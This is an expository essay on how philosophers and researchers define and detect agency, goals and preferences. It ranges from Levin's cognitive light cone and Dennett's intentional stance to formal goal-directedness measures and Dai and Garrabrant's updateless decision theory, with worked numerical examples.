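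Flatworms show that a target can change without any change in the genes. When researchers briefly blocked the channels through which the cells of a *Dugesia japonica* worm exchange signals, the worm regrew with two heads. According to *Physiological controls of large-scale patterning in planarian regeneration*, such worms keep regenerating two heads when cut again in plain water, long after the drug has left their tissues. *On a Model of Pattern Regeneration Based on Cell Memory* notes that they have the same genome as one-headed worms. The treatment affects many cells, so it is not microscopic in Flint's sense, but it is brief, and it changes what the worm's body rebuilds without removing the ability to rebuild.

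Retargetability does not distinguish preferences from beliefs. Making the thermometer read wrongly redirects a thermostat as easily as turning its dial does, but only turning the dial changes its goal.

For some designs, we could tell beliefs from preferences by waiting to see whether the system undoes the change. Beliefs would be the states that the system revises in response to evidence, and preferences those that it keeps. For example, a thermostat that can compare its thermometer with a second one might correct the false reading and leave the dial alone. The test fails for a robot that stores a backup copy of its goal, because the robot will also undo changes to the goal. It can also fail for people, who may keep a false belief for life if nothing ever contradicts it.

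### Levin's cognitive light cone

Some biologists and cognitive scientists accept that agents care about things, and look for this caring in the physical organisation of living bodies. In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"*, Levin (2019) uses "goal" to mean a state that a feedback system works to bring about, which can be modelled as an attractor. This is close to Flint's target set. For example, if an experimenter displaces a tadpole's eyes and jaws, they move along unusual paths until they form a largely normal frog face, and then stop.

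Levin defines an individual by the scale and type of goals it can pursue. Its "cognitive light cone" marks the most distant events, in space and time, that it can measure and tries to regulate. The name comes from relativity, where an event's light cone contains everything that could affect it or be affected by it. A tick's cone covers little more than its immediate surroundings. A dog remembers a good deal, but Levin thinks you could not get it to care about what will happen several miles away or in two weeks. People plan decades ahead, and sometimes for the whole planet.

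These boundaries can move. A healthy cell in an organ works with its neighbours to maintain a structure that may outlast it by many years. If it loses contact with their signals, it may become cancerous and treat the rest of the body as its environment. Levin says that the cell's self has shrunk, not that the cell has become more selfish, because it always served its own self. So goals determine where the individual ends. His account is thoroughly physical, but it is more a version of the preference definition than a rival to it.

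The 2019 definition fits poorly with people who worry about things they can't affect. Levin mentions people who are troubled by the eventual fate of the sun, and although he adds that some are working on long-distance space travel, most can only worry. Doctor, Witkowski, Levin and colleagues (2022) therefore draw two cones in *Biology, Buddhism, and AI: Care as the Driver of Intelligence*. The physical light cone contains the states an agent can reach. The "care light cone" contains the states it cares about, including some too far away ever to interact with it.

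That solves the problem of the sun, but it makes the definition less closely connected to physics. Doctor and colleagues also describe the things you care about as those you "actively spend energy on trying to achieve". Someone who hopes that there is life in a galaxy beyond our reach spends no energy on making it so. If the hope counts as caring, something other than effort must show that the person has it, such as a brain state or what the person would do if the galaxy were within reach.

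Their definition of care raises a similar question, because it relies on already knowing which states are better for the agent. They call the difference between an agent's current state and its optimal state "stress", and define care as concern for relieving stress. A ball halfway up a slope is also some distance from the bottom, but we don't say that it is under stress, because we don't think the bottom is optimal *for the ball*.

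### Care from a body that can perish

One could answer that question by saying that better states are those that help the agent survive. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, try to derive care from two facts about bodies. The first is that an agent's sensors, its motors and the policy connecting them are part of the world and can be damaged by it. The second is that, unless the agent acts to prevent it, the agent drifts toward "terminal states", from which no action can take it to any other state.

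They argue that to stay out of terminal states for long, an agent should keep its options open. They measure options by "empowerment", the influence of the agent's actions on its future. In the simplest case, if four actions lead reliably to four different states, the agent's empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a terminal state, every action leads to the same place, so empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0. Care for oneself is supposed to become care for others because other agents can add to one's options or take them away, which gives an agent reason to protect helpful ones. An agent that is uncertain where its boundary lies may even come to treat reliable partners as part of itself.

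Christov-Moore and colleagues do not test this derivation. They define the terms, outline a framework for reinforcement learning (training by reward), and list ways to make a simulated agent vulnerable, such as letting its motors weaken with wear or making the sharpness of its sensors depend on its energy supply. They cite other people's experiments as evidence.

The most relevant of these gives the derivation only limited support. In simulations where two agents both had to keep their internal states in balance to survive, an agent helped its partner only when its own drive included the partner's departure from balance. Being able to observe the partner's condition was not enough. Christov-Moore and colleagues take this to show the value of extending the self to include others. But both kinds of agent could perish, and they differed in what their drives contained, so care for the partner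 seems to have come from the preference structure rather than from mortality.

They also cite a simulation in which an agent gave up some of its freedom of action to let a pet move more. The agent had no explicit goal of helping, but its representation of the world included the pet's states, and it was trying to keep as many futures open as possible. This is better evidence that concern for others can arise without anyone programming it in, though that concern depends on whose states the representation includes.

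### The gap between a system and its observer

An observer could always describe the ball as seeking the valley floor. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, try to separate such "as-if" descriptions from what a system does for itself. They require a loop in which the system compresses the details of its many small parts into a few large-scale variables ("internal coarse-graining"), and those variables constrain what the small parts do next ("downward causation"). The bacterium *E. coli*, for example, responds to a rise in temperature by turning down its genes for respiration, before the drop in oxygen that usually follows.

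They then distinguish two gaps. The internal gap is the difference between the state the system anticipates and the one that occurs, and it prompts the system to correct itself. The external gap is the difference between the system's own dynamics and the observer's model of the system. An agent must have the loop and also generate its own constraints, so that its organisation does not come from someone else's design.

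Neither gap comes with a numerical score. Horibe and Suzuki call the external gap an "organizational distinction rather than a statistical discrepancy", and their verdicts are conceptual:

| System | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling stone | Not an agent | No internal compression of any kind |
| Watt governor, which regulates an engine's speed | Not an agent | Feedback, but no internal compression |
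| Large language model | Not an agent | Has the loop, but its designers chose the objective |
| Bacterium | Minimal agent | Maintains its own metabolism |
| Human | Fullest agency | Adds long-term commitments and a view of itself |

Flint would count a stone rolling down a valley as a weak optimizing system, which shows how far Horibe and Suzuki's approach is from his. Their approach also reverses Yudkowsky's. He speaks of a mind because an as-if model succeeds, whereas Horibe and Suzuki look for organisation that no fixed as-if model captures.

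The gap matters less than it seems to. Horibe and Suzuki note that the chemistry by which *E. coli* navigates is mathematically equivalent to an observer's model of optimal navigation. They say that one must disturb the environment to see whether the bacterium reorganises itself, and that even a perfect match between model and system would not settle the matter, which depends on how the system's dynamics arose. An engineer's exact copy of a bacterium might therefore fail the test at first, even if it behaved just like the original from then on. If so, agency depends on something outside both the configuration space and the future path. It is also debatable why an objective from natural selection should belong to the bacterium when one from training does not belong to a trained model.

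### Caring about what comes after one's own end

Horibe and Suzuki, like Christov-Moore and colleagues, connect agency with staying in existence, but persistence is only one of many targets an optimizing system can have. The program that computes the square root of two stops when it has the answer. A robot could use up its last battery getting the ball to the valley floor, and Flint would still count the whole as an optimizing system. Things can also persist without optimizing anything, as a rock on a beach does for centuries.

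Survival is a means to nearly every other goal, but an agent that values it only as a means should give it up when something it cares about more requires the sacrifice. The same applies to keeping one's options open, since pursuing any particular goal usually closes off alternatives.

The harder cases concern what happens after the agent dies. Suppose a woman with a month to live can leave her savings to a school or to a casino. Either way, she has the same options for that month and then reaches the same terminal state. Her own survival and empowerment give her no reason to prefer either, but she may care enough to give up one of her last good days to sign the will. A preference ordering can represent this concern because it can rank outcomes in which she no longer exists.

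Christov-Moore and colleagues could answer that her self has expanded to include the pupils, much as Levin says a cell serves the longer-lived goals of its organ. But they base this expansion on reliable coordination and a shared future, and she can have neither with pupils who are not yet born. If we include the pupils in her self simply because she cares about them, the boundary of the self depends on her caring and can't explain why she cares.

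Flint's definition handles the woman's death easily. The system consists of her, the lawyers, the bank and the town, and it can keep moving toward a funded school after she dies, even if a clerk loses the will and has to find a copy. But the definition gives no sense in which the target was hers rather than the bank's. Flint would regard asking whose target it was as another case of asking which part of a system does the orbiting.

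## Agents, devices and observed behaviour

Under Flint's definition, we can't ask whose target a system moved toward, but we ask that kind of question constantly in daily life. We pick out one part of a scene, such as a mouse or a robot, and say that it wants something. According to Dennett, we are right to say so if it helps us predict what the mouse or robot will do. The evidence for preferences is then behaviour, which someone has to interpret.

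### The physical and intentional stances

The physical stance, predicting behaviour from physics alone, works well for a rock sliding down a slope. For a mouse, it is usually easier to take the intentional stance and reason from beliefs and desires. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) sets out Dennett's procedure for this. You work out which beliefs the thing ought to have, given its place in the world, and which desires it ought to have, given its purpose. You then predict that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires.

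The two kinds of attribution depend on each other. We infer what people have noticed partly from what they care about. Suppose two friends are talking in a pub where a television is showing a football match. If only one of them follows football, we would expect only that friend to know the score, though both could see the screen.

Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone, without mentioning beliefs or desires. He thinks they would still miss something real. A stockbroker can order the same shares with many different movements of the fingers and vocal cords, and we can see what these movements have in common only by taking the intentional stance. As jbkjr puts the position, there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent, but how well the intentional stance works on it for a given observer is an objective fact.

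### Weighing agents against devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn the choice between stances into a calculation. They describe a device by its input-output map, which gives the probability of each output after each history of inputs and outputs. They describe an agent by the utility function it optimises. That function and a model of the environment determine which outputs are best, and the agent produces those outputs, apart from occasional errors.

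Some things are easier to describe by their preferences, and others by their mechanism. If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so we may as well use Newton's laws. Preferences are more useful for describing the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. A mechanical description would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts much of what the network does, even when it reacts to each position without searching ahead.

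To compare the two, an observer lists some possible devices and some possible agents, gives each one a weight, and averages the probabilities they assign to the observed path. If the observer considers "agent" and "device" equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) ÷ [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)]

Suppose a robot makes six moves on a grid, each of them up, down, left or right. The observer's only device hypothesis is that the robot moves at random, which gives the path a probability of (1/4)⁶ = 1/4,096. The agent hypothesis is that the robot wants to reach one of 16 squares, all equally likely, and makes the best move for its goal with probability 0.9. One of the 16 goals fits all six moves, and the others fit so badly that we can ignore them. The agent hypothesis therefore gives the path a probability of 1/16 × 0.9⁶ = 0.033, which is 136 times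 the probability under the device hypothesis.

A second observer watches the same six moves and differs from the first only in its list of possible devices. This list replaces random motion with 16 equally likely fixed rules, such as "go straight until you meet a wall, then turn right", and one of them produces exactly this path. The device hypothesis now gives the path a probability of 1/16 = 0.0625, so the comparison favours "device" by 1.9 to 1.

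"Device" would still be slightly more probable than "agent" with a list of 30 rules, but less probable with 31. Watching for longer doesn't help the agent hypothesis, because each further move that fits both the rule and the goal multiplies its likelihood by another 0.9. After 20 such moves, "device" is favoured by 8 to 1. Orseau and colleagues average over all error rates from 0 to 1 instead of fixing one in advance. Under the agent hypothesis, six best moves out of six then have a probability of 1/7, so the second observer favours "device" by 7 to 1.

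The starting odds also matter. Someone who thinks that only one moving object in a thousand is an agent would put the probability of "agent" at 12% even after seeing evidence that favours it by 136 to 1.

### A triangle among balloons

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four balloons of different colours. Their four agent hypotheses each had a different balloon as the goal. Their devices could respond only to the last move and to whatever was directly in front, which could be a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons. That makes 24 situations and about 280 trillion possible fixed rules. In effect, the device hypothesis learns a habit for each situation. The first time a situation comes up, every move has probability 1/4. The second time, the move made the first time has probability 2/5.

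Each score below is the negative natural logarithm of the path's probability under one hypothesis. Lower scores are better, and a gap of 2.3 means a tenfold difference in probability.

| Path of the triangle | Device score | Agent score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
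| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Makes 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

The clumsy route to the blue balloon favours "agent" by nearly 100,000 to 1, because the balloon is so hard to reach that even a poor route is unlikely to be an accident. The triangle that switches counts as an agent only if agents can change their goals. With fixed goals, the agent score is 92.14 and the evidence strongly favours "device".

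Orseau and colleagues admit that one could be tempted to say the triangle in the fourth row wants to avoid walls, but they reply that a simple rule explains its path without any intention. The calculation did not compare these two explanations, because avoiding walls was not among the four goals. For the random path, guessing that every move is random would have scored 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, better than either hypothesis, so "device" was only the better of two poor fits.

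The experimenters chose the triangle's moves themselves, so no run had a true answer for the method to find. This suits a definition that is meant to be relative to an observer, but it also means the experiments could not have shown the method to be wrong.

Orseau and colleagues consider eliminating the observer's influence by counting every possible program as a device and giving shorter programs more weight. They find that this nearly removes the distinction between agents and devices, because some of these programs contain a general planner together with a goal. Describing an agent as a device therefore never adds more than a fixed length, that of the planner. They suggest also penalising slow programs, which would count against devices that plan. But almost anything could then look like an agent, because agents' planning would not be penalised. To compensate, they propose a heavier penalty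 on complicated goals. The observer again has to decide how to balance these penalties.

### Every fixed rule is optimal for something

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ask which goals and beliefs an observer could attribute to a system without inconsistency. They assume that the observer knows the system's whole policy. An attribution is an imagined environment, which they call a "teleo-environment", that specifies how the world responds to the system's actions and when the system succeeds. The attribution is permissible if no other policy would have a better chance of succeeding at least once.

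They find that every policy has at least one such interpretation, though perhaps a trivial one. A deterministic policy is the only optimal policy in some teleo-environment, such as one where any departure from it makes success impossible. A policy with random choices can't be uniquely optimal, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies that would do just as well. The proofs are in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).

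McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and a challenge to anyone who, like Orseau and colleagues, hopes to recognise agents by their behaviour. If the observer allows all goals and beliefs, no deterministic behaviour can be evidence that a system isn't an agent. Orseau and colleagues can answer that a goal which just restates the policy is very long and deserves little weight. McGregor and colleagues doubt that attributing such goals is ever useful, and they list as a limitation that their framework has no way to rank attributions.

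A teleo-environment specifies goals and beliefs together. Suppose an injured hiker sends a distress call that has a 90% chance of getting through, and hears nothing back. The hiker can send one more call, on channel A or channel B. On A, it will get through only if the first call did, and on B, only if the first call did not. Channel A leaves the chance of at least one successful call at 90%, while channel B raises it to 100%, so the hiker should choose B.

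An observer who sees the hiker choose B can read the choice in two ways. The hiker may be certain that the first call failed, or may think it very likely succeeded and not care about a second success. McGregor and colleagues prove that both readings are permissible. If an observer can permissibly attribute certain beliefs to an optimal agent, those beliefs remain permissible when they are updated by Bayes' rule on the assumption, at every step, that the agent has not yet succeeded, whether or not it has. The hiker makes the same choices under both readings, which differ only in how much of each choice comes from belief and how much from preference.

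McGregor and colleagues' framework treats beliefs as the same if they describe the same state of the world. In their example, it cannot describe a system as believing that a jar contains seven biscuits without also believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. Telling these beliefs apart would require some account of how the system processes information.

### Beliefs in the machinery

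Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, do examine a system's internal workings. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent's rewards depend on a hidden state and the agent has only indirect evidence of that state. Biehl and Virgo ask whether an observer can interpret the system's internal states as beliefs about the hidden state. This interpretation must meet two conditions. Whenever an input moves the system from one internal state to another, the second belief must be the result of updating the first on that input by Bayes' rule. Every output must also be the best action according to the current belief. If both conditions hold, Biehl and Virgo call the system together with the decision problem an agent.

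Suppose a counter adds one each time a coin lands heads and subtracts one each time it lands tails, and a light is on whenever the count is 2 or more. We can interpret this machine as an agent that believes the coin is biased, with a 3/4 chance of landing on one side, and wants to know which side. Each head triples the odds that the coin favours heads, so a count of 1 means odds of 3 to 1 and a count of 2 means 9 to 1. The light signals that the coin favours heads. Because it comes on at 9 to 1 but not at 3 to 1, the agent must consider a false signal between three and nine times as bad as a correct one is good.

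This reading passes both tests, but so does another. If the machine believes the bias is only 2/3, a count of 1 means odds of 2 to 1 and a count of 2 means odds of 4 to 1, so a false signal must be between two and four times as bad. Even if we can see every internal state of the counter, we can't tell whether the machine is confident and strongly averse to false signals, or less confident and less averse to them.

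The beliefs must be consistent, but Biehl and Virgo don't require them to be true, so the counter qualifies even if the coin is fair. They do require exact Bayesian updating. If the counter cannot go above 99, the hundredth head leaves its state unchanged when the belief should grow stronger, and the reading fails. Real brains and computers have limits of this kind, and Biehl and Virgo say approximate reasoning is outside the scope of their definition.

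### Changing what the actions do

Kenton and colleagues describe the method of Orseau and colleagues as a test of how far a goal compresses a system's behaviour, and they raise two objections to it. First, the description of a single yes-or-no choice is already so short that no goal could shorten it. Second, the method uses only what a system actually does, so it could wrongly classify a system as an agent when its behaviour fits a goal by luck, as with the rock that blocks a pipe. Their own test of adaptation avoids both problems, because even a system with a single yes-or-no choice can adapt.

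The main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. It can choose to go left or right, but the squares are icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. Choosing right gives the mouse a 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% chance of getting the cheese, and choosing left gives it 30%. If we make the ice so slippery that the mouse slips three-quarters of the time, these figures swap. A mouse that wants the cheese, and has had enough trials to learn about the ice, will then choose left.

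The mouse would also change its choice if we moved most of the cheese to the left, so it responds both to what determines its position and to what determines whether it gets cheese. To find out whether it values its position, the cheese or both for their own sake, Kenton and colleagues cut the links between them. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse will stop adapting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, so there are no more links to cut, and the mouse will keep adapting to changes in where the cheese is. Of the methods covered here, this one comes closest to finding by experiment what an agent cares about.

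Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure built on such experiments correctly identifies every decision and everything that agents value for its own sake, but the proof rests on strong assumptions. Agents must always choose optimally, must know about every change the experimenter makes, and must not switch between equally good policies for no reason. The experimenter must be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any way. Real mice make mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that mistakes can hide preferences.

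### Measuring goal-directedness

A system may also pursue a goal badly, or only some of the time. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define a score that allows for this, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. For a given utility function, they consider every level of success a system could have. At each level, they take the most random policy that does exactly that well, so as not to assume anything beyond the level of success. The score is how much better the best of these models predicts the system's choices than random guessing does:

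score = average of ln m(choice) − ln(1/k)

where m is the best model and k is the number of options.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes toward it 80% of the time. The best model predicts "toward the cheese" with probability 0.8, so its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. So does one that always avoids it, because consistent avoidance is just as unlikely to happen by chance.

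MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling the utilities does not change the goal-directedness score, and that the score is zero for any goal the system cannot affect, such as one about yesterday's weather. They also computed the score for a simulated agent crossing a windy grid beside a cliff. As they made the agent's moves more random, the score fell toward zero. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, since reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying.

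The score compares a goal only with pure chance, as the first observer of the six-move robot did, so a mouse with a simple reflex to turn toward the smell of cheese would score the same 0.69 as one that plans its route. The score also depends on the choice of variables. MacDermott and colleagues note that, given enough possible utility functions, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed with respect to its own actions, which is also McGregor and colleagues' result. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the observer choose which effects on the world the goal may concern. If the observer overlooks the effect the system actually aims for, the score may be misleadingly low.

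Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare two ways of producing a policy: choosing a goal at random and finding a policy that is close to optimal for it, or choosing a policy at random. A policy is goal-directed to the extent that the first method is more likely to produce it than the second. Suppose a policy says whether to go left, go right or stay on each square of a five-square corridor. The walls rule out one move at each end, so there are 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108 policies. If the possible goals are to be on a particular square, there are five goals, each with one optimal policy. The first method produces each of these five policies with probability 1/5 and the second with probability 1/108, a ratio of about 22. A policy of pacing between two squares scores zero, unless the observer adds pacing to the list of goals.

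All of these scores depend on the situations in which the observer has seen the system. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to different parts of the environment. In a comment on jbkjr's essay, the AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that the intentional stance may predict a system well in every situation so far without giving any reason to expect it to do so in a new one. jbkjr replied that one can require the predictions to hold in new situations, but agreed that explaining why they would hold takes further assumptions about how the system works inside.

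In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues argue that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference. They consider four properties that earlier writers had proposed as essential to agency: being an individual, being the source of one's actions, having goals, and adapting. They argue that whether a system has each property depends on a choice the observer must make first, such as where to draw the system's boundary or which goals to exclude as trivial. This is a philosophical argument, not a theorem. It doesn't make agency a matter of taste, because observers who agree on a frame can still be wrong about what they find. But if they are right that agency depends on the frame, behaviour alone can't reveal an agent's preferences to an observer who has made no such choices.

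### A table that copies an agent

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* points out that systems that behave alike can have very different internal mechanisms. The extreme case is a lookup table. One robot might plan its way to a balloon. A second robot could make the same moves without planning, by looking up its observations so far in a table that lists the first robot's next move after every possible history of observations. Ned Block used a table of this kind in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to argue that intelligence is not just a matter of behaviour. His example was a machine that holds an hour's sensible conversation by looking up stored replies.

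Any test based only on responses must classify both robots the same way. This includes the test from Kenton and colleagues, even though the table can't learn. If someone reverses the original robot's controls, the robot detects the change through its observations. The table has rows for those observations too, so the robot that uses it changes its moves exactly when the original does.

The second robot, with its table, can pass even Biehl and Virgo's test, which examines internal states. It has to keep track of the history so far to find the right row, and an observer can interpret each history as the belief the original robot would have had after it. If the original robot's beliefs followed Bayes' rule, the beliefs attributed to the second robot will too.

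Flint's retargetability does separate the two robots. A small change to the first robot's memory can send it to a different balloon. Redirecting the second would require rewriting a large share of the table's rows, because no single part of the table contains the goal. People who think of preferences as patterns of choice should accept that the table prefers the balloon just as much as the original robot does. Those who think of preferences as inner states can say that the first robot had the preference and the table only records what that preference led to.

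The usual reply is that nobody could build such a table. This is a good reply when we are drawing inferences about actual animals and machines, but a weaker defence of a definition. If the robot can see six kinds of cell, six moves already require 55,986 rows. A system that receives only one yes-or-no signal each second would need more rows after four and a half minutes than there are atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰). Anything that fits inside a skull and behaves sensibly for years therefore can't be a bare table. But if agency *consists* in behaviour, the imaginary table is an agent, however large it is.

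### The agent structure problem

If real systems can't be lookup tables, they must produce their behaviour in some more compact way, which may or may not have to involve beliefs and preferences. The "agent structure problem" is to find the conditions under which agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) treats behaviour as agent-like if it steers the world toward preferred states in a wide range of environments. It divides agent-like structure into a model of the world, a representation of values, and a planning module that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions.

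The range has to be wide because simple environments have simple solutions. In a maze without loops, a robot can always find the exit by keeping to the left-hand wall, without a model or a plan. *Agent*, a page by the research group Dovetail, argues informally that variety should help because actions that improve matters in one environment will make them worse in another. A system that does well in all of them must use its observations to work out which one it is in, so it must have some kind of model. This argument does not account for the table, which also responds differently to each environment, but only because it has separate rows for each.

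Altair therefore proposes to limit the length of a policy's description. A table needs a row for every history, which makes it about the longest possible description of its behaviour, so a limit would exclude it while admitting compressed versions. He also suggests testing policies in more environments than a finite table has rows for. He hopes for a theorem that gives a minimum amount of agent structure for any policy, based on the length of its description, how long it has run and how close its performance is to ideal. He would like this minimum to approach 100% as the tests get longer and the performance improves.

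No such theorem exists. Altair says the idea isn't yet even a conjecture, because most of the terms, including the degree of agent structure, are undefined. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* calls it a "pre-formal conjecture" and traces its recent history to a short post by Garrabrant in 2019 and a later one by John Wentworth, who offered a reward for progress. Dovetail's research problems also still include finding a formal criterion for whether a system contains an agent, and where.

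A policy may be able to perform well everywhere without any agent structure, and Altair would find a proof of that just as exciting. Readers have suggested counterexamples in the comments on Wentworth's post, *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022). His version of the claim concerns systems that steer distant parts of the world into a small set of states. A nuclear bomb reliably affects distant objects, but it doesn't fit this description because it scatters them into a vast number of arrangements. A virus is a harder case, because it can steer a whole population into coughing without any model of people or any plan. The commenter who proposed it added that one might say something with goals must have built the virus. Kenton and colleagues similarly count the thermostat as an agent only together with its designers. But viruses come from natural selection, and it is as unclear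 whether selection has preferences as whether the virus does.

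## Dai and Garrabrant on caring about possible worlds

An agent's behaviour often fits several combinations of beliefs and preferences, as the hiker's choice of channel B did. Wei Dai, a cryptographer, and Scott Garrabrant, who wrote with Demski about the problems of embedded agents, have proposed treating an agent's most basic beliefs as part of what it cares about. If the heat pump's preferences include both its cost function and how much it cares about worlds with each kind of wiring, those preferences determine its policy without separate beliefs.

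### Four readings of probability

Dai (2009), in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, starts from the idea that probabilities are weights on possible worlds, where a world is a complete history. He is mainly interested in an agent's prior, the weights it has before it observes anything. He considers four things they might mean:

- Only one world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is.
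- All possible worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one the agent is in.
- Some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real each one is. Supporters call this quantity "reality fluid".
- All possible worlds are real, and the weights measure how much the agent cares about each one.

Dai finds something arbitrary in all of these views about which possible worlds are real. If only one world is real, it seems arbitrary which one. We must also have been very lucky, since most possible worlds are lifeless. If all of them are real, an agent that has seen nothing has no reason to think it is in one rather than another, but it can't give infinitely many worlds equal weights that add up to 1. If some worlds have more "reality fluid" than others, we still need to explain why.

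Any choice of weights over possible worlds contains information, even though a prior is supposed to represent total ignorance. One popular prior treats each world as the output of a computer program and gives more weight to shorter programs. But the length of a program depends on the programming language. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, David Matolcsi (2026) points out that in some contrived language, the laws of physics plus Bigfoot standing in the next room could be written as a very short program.

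Dai leans toward the fourth reading because it leaves the most room for arbitrariness. People may be allowed arbitrary values, even if they aren't allowed arbitrary beliefs. He admits that this may only add another hard problem to those already grouped under "values".

### Ten people or thirty

Suppose an agent must choose between two rescue plans, and the laws of physics may be simple or complex. Plan A saves 10 people in the simple world and nobody in the complex one. Plan B saves 30 people in the complex world and nobody in the simple one. If the agent has credence 0.8 in the simple world and cares equally about people in both, plan A is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 and plan B is worth 0.2 × 30 = 6, so it should choose A.

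A second agent thinks that both worlds are real and that it is making the same choice in each. It has no credences to assign, but it gives 0.8 of its care to the simple world and 0.2 to the complex one. The plans are again worth 8 and 6. These weights are a caring measure, and one can combine them with credences in a single formula:

value(a) = Σ P(w) × C(w) × U(w, a), summed over all possible worlds w

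Here C(w) is how much the agent cares about world w. Only the product of P and C affects the choice, so one can shift weight between them without changing what the agent does. This freedom also matters for Savage's and Jeffrey's theories of decision.

Caring more about a world does not mean wanting to be in it. In *terminal and instrumental beliefs*, Garrabrant imagines a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. He cares nine times as much about futures with heads as about futures with tails. He would rather have a dollar if the coin lands heads than a dollar if it lands tails, but he doesn't hope for heads.

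Garrabrant introduced his view in an imaginary dialogue in 2014. One speaker hears about creatures in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that change by simple fixed rules. The creatures have built a civilisation, and one of them may destroy it. The speaker hopes they survive, even though he will never learn the outcome, and he still hopes so when he hears that nobody will finish the simulation. He cares about what would happen under those rules, which is a mathematical fact. When he hears that the rules are actually so complicated that they take millions of bits to describe, he still hopes the creatures survive, but much less strongly.

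This goes further than Dai's fourth reading, in which all the worlds are real. Garrabrant's speaker doesn't think "real" means anything here. He recognises only mathematical structures and how much he cares about each.

### Choosing a policy before the evidence

The two agents would presumably differ when they learn something. Evidence should change an agent's credences, but it is less clear why evidence should change what the agent cares about. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009), the agent never updates its weights. It is a program with preferences about how other programs run, including programs that contain it, and the physical universe counts as one such program. When it receives an input, it works out which output would make those programs run the way it prefers most.

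Suppose the agent with the rescue plans sees a lamp before it chooses. The lamp is green in 90% of cases in the simple world and in 30% of cases in the complex one. The agent's care then divides into 0.72 for the simple world with a green lamp, 0.08 for simple with red, 0.06 for complex with green and 0.14 for complex with red. It has four possible policies:

| Policy | Value |
|---|---|
| Plan A whatever the lamp shows | 7.2 + 0.8 = 8 |
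| Plan B whatever the lamp shows | 1.8 + 4.2 = 6 |
| Plan A on green, plan B on red | 7.2 + 4.2 = 11.4 |
| Plan B on green, plan A on red | 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6 |

An agent with ordinary credences reaches the same policy by Bayes' rule. Seeing a red lamp lowers its credence in the simple world from 0.8 to 0.08 ÷ 0.22 = 0.36, which makes plan B better. The caring agent still cares about the green-lamp worlds as much as before, but it can ignore them because what it does on seeing red makes no difference to them. Dai gives the example of predicting the colours of balls drawn from an urn that contains five red and five white balls. After one red ball, the prediction with the best average score over all possible orders is a 4/9 chance of another red, as Bayes' rule implies.

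The two methods give different answers in a problem called counterfactual mugging. In Dai's version, the agent has $100 and someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, a stranger asks for the $100. On tails, the stranger pays the agent $10,000 if a reliable predictor finds that the agent would have paid on heads. If the coin lands heads, an agent that updates on the result refuses, because paying would leave it with nothing and refusing would leave it with $100. But before the toss, a policy of paying leaves the agent with 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10,100 = $5,050 on average, and a policy of refusing leaves it with $100. An agent that follows the policy it would have chosen in advance therefore pays.

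This approach became known as updateless decision theory. In the original version, the agent chose an output only for the input it had received. This can fail when copies of an agent have to coordinate, so in 2010 Dai revised the theory to have the agent choose a whole policy at once, with an output for every possible input. Suppose two copies, numbered 1 and 2, win a prize only if they press different buttons. Neither can tell from its own number alone which button to press, but an agent choosing a whole policy can pick "1 presses left, 2 presses right". A comment under the 2009 post suggests a similar rule, in which the agent gives the output its creator would have entered for that input in a lookup table, given enough time to fill in the best output for every input.

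Someone who reads the weights as credences can also decide in advance to pay the stranger. It is harder to explain why they should still pay after seeing heads, when the chance of tails is gone. On the caring reading, the tails world is still there, and giving up $100 in one world to gain $10,000 in another is a good deal. Updateless choice doesn't require this reading, but is much less strange with it.

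### Anticipation and error

The other speaker in Garrabrant's dialogue objects that someone without credences can't expect to see a simple world. The speaker without credences replies that he prepares for simple observations because his actions matter more to him in simple worlds, and asks how that differs from anticipation. Matolcsi similarly describes anticipating an event as thinking about its consequences, and surprise as being in a situation one has made no plans for.

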